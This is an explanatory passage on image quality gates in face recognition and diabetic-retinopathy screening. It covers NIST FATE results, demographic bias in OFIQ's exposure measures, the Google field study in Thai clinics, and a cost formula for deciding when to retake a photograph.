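NIST also tests whether software can measure a specific defect. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11*, Yang, Grother and colleagues (2024) added known amounts of damage to police mugshots and computed the rank correlation between the amount of damage and the software's score. The table gives the absolute values of the correlations from the April 2024 edition, so 1 means the scores rank the images exactly by amount of damage.

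| Defect | Test images | Best submission | Secunet's submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 8,000 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| JPEG compression | 500 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Motion blur, up to 20 pixels | 6,000 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

The first two figures in the last column are for the algorithms that OFIQ uses for sharpness and compression. The third is for a motion blur measure that is missing from Yang's list of OFIQ's components. Tams reports that one candidate method didn't distinguish motion blur from ordinary blur, which may partly explain why the measure is optional in the standard. A gate could still catch some motion blur through the sharpness score, because motion blur also removes fine detail.

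Some submissions had the scale backwards. On Gaussian blur, where the target correlation was −1, a submission from the company Seamfix scored +0.55. A quality check built on it would tend to reject the sharpest photographs. Another company, ROC, improved its correlation from +0.28 to −0.71 between two submissions two months apart.

Even a perfect ordering by blur width wouldn't guarantee a good gate, because the same blur is larger relative to a small face than to a large one. In the blur test, the eyes in the unblurred mugshots are between about 15 and 600 pixels apart, so a blur with a standard deviation of 5 pixels is about a third of the smallest distance and less than 1% of the largest. In a preliminary study, Yang divides the blur by the distance between the eyes and finds that similarity scores for photographs of the same person fall as this ratio rises from below 0.01 to between 0.03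 and 0.04.

Agreement with experts isn't enough to judge a quality check either. Nadali, Kabbani and Busch (2025) compared five algorithms for motion blur in faces. Densenet169 came closest to expert opinion, but CNN-R was the best at predicting recognition performance.

### Who gets rejected

An average error rate can hide the fact that a quality check mostly rejects one group of people. According to Biometix, OFIQ's under-exposure measure uses the share of dark pixels. A correctly exposed photograph of a person with dark skin has more dark pixels, so the measure can wrongly indicate under-exposure.

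*OFIQ Evaluation* (Gentric, 2024) reports that OFIQ's overall score puts women at a disadvantage and that its brightness and dynamic range measures perform poorly on darker skin. Gentric works for IDEMIA, which submits its own quality software to NIST, so IDEMIA has an interest in the comparison. But eu-LISA also describes the variation in the exposure measures as known, and it plans new algorithms for the next version, OFIQ-2. In November 2024, NIST added an analysis of the overall score by sex and region of birth.

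An operator can test a quality check for bias between groups by having staff review a sample of the photographs it rejected and comparing the share of usable ones in each group.

### The Thai eye clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede and colleagues at Google, 2020) is the best-known account of a quality gate in daily use. It is a field study of 11 clinics in Thailand. Diabetic retinopathy damages the blood vessels of the retina and can cause blindness, but a photograph of the back of the eye can reveal it early. Nurses at the clinics already took these photographs and sent them to specialists, who could take weeks to reply. Google's system was meant to give an answer within minutes.

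The system did not grade images that fell below its quality standard. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. If there was one image per eye, and failures in a patient's two eyes were independent, 38% of patients would have had at least one image rejected. If failures always affected both eyes, the figure would be 21%.

Lighting was a large part of the problem. Pupils narrow in bright light, so less light from the retina reaches the camera, and only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could make dark enough. The quality standard was also strict, and it rejected slightly blurred images that nurses felt able to read themselves.

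Under the original rules, a patient whose image failed the quality check had to see a specialist, often at another site on another day. Some patients faced a long journey and lost wages with no evidence that they had the disease. Nurses spent time retaking images and had to explain referrals they thought unnecessary. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study for this reason. The team later changed the rules so that specialists first reviewed the rejected images and the patient's records.

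Google's system belongs to an earlier generation of models, and the 21% figure depends on those rooms, cameras and patients as much as on the software. The rule change is the more lasting result because it reduced the burden of each rejection without changing the gate's threshold.

### Later results from eye screening

In 2022, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published a larger study of Google's system, covering 7,651 patients at nine sites in Thailand's national screening programme. The system detected 91.4% of the cases of sight-threatening retinopathy and correctly cleared 95.4% of the patients without it. The programme referred 31.5% of all patients because of disease, poor eyesight or images that the system couldn't grade. This figure shows the total load on specialists, but not how much of it came from ungradable images.

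Taking better photographs can reduce rejections without loosening the threshold. In 2021, Ipp and colleagues published a US trial of another system, EyeArt, in which staff used drops to widen the pupils of patients whose first photographs failed. The software could then grade about 97% of eyes. The drops take time to work and blur the patient's vision for hours, but this is usually less inconvenient than a second journey.

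Studies often calculate accuracy only on the images that passed the quality gate, so their figures need careful interpretation. Suppose 100 patients have the disease, the gate rejects images from 20 of them, and the model detects the disease in 72 of the other 80. The reported sensitivity is 90%. If the clinic refers everyone with a rejected image, 92 of the 100 reach a specialist, but if it sends them home, only 72 do. The rejected group may also be sicker than average, since a cataract or bleeding inside the eye can spoil the photograph.

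### Weighing the two errors

NIST describes the two mistakes in terms of who pays later. Rejecting a usable image costs money and time at once, while accepting an unusable one causes recognition errors afterwards. Taking a new photograph is worthwhile when

$$(p - p')\,C_{\text{error}} > C_{\text{retake}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the current image leads to an error, $p'$ is the chance with a new image, and the two $C$ values are the losses from an error and from a retake. Suppose a failed match at a border leads to a three-minute manual check, and a new photograph takes ten seconds. A retake then saves time on average if it lowers the risk of failure by more than 10/180, or about 5.6 percentage points.

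The formula depends on how much a second attempt improves the result, not on how bad the first image is. A traveller who moved will probably do better on the second try, but a traveller with an outdated passport picture or a patient with a cataract won't, because $p'$ is the same as $p$. After one or two failed attempts, the system should send such people to a human instead of asking for another photograph.

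The consequences of a poor image also explain why the ISO standard requires more checks for passport photographs. A poor photograph taken at an automatic gate affects only that crossing, but a passport photograph may be used for ten years. If a poor one raises the chance of failure from 2% to 10% on each of 20 trips, it causes 1.6 extra manual checks on average.

In eye screening, accepting an unusable image can lead to a patient losing their sight. A model that receives a dark, blurred photograph may return "no disease" in the usual format, and the patient may not come back for a year. This risk justifies a strict quality check where a specialist can read the rejected images the same day. But if patients whose images are rejected must travel for a day to see a specialist, some will never make the trip, and their disease can go undetected too. Before setting the threshold, the clinic should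 therefore count how many referred patients reach a specialist.
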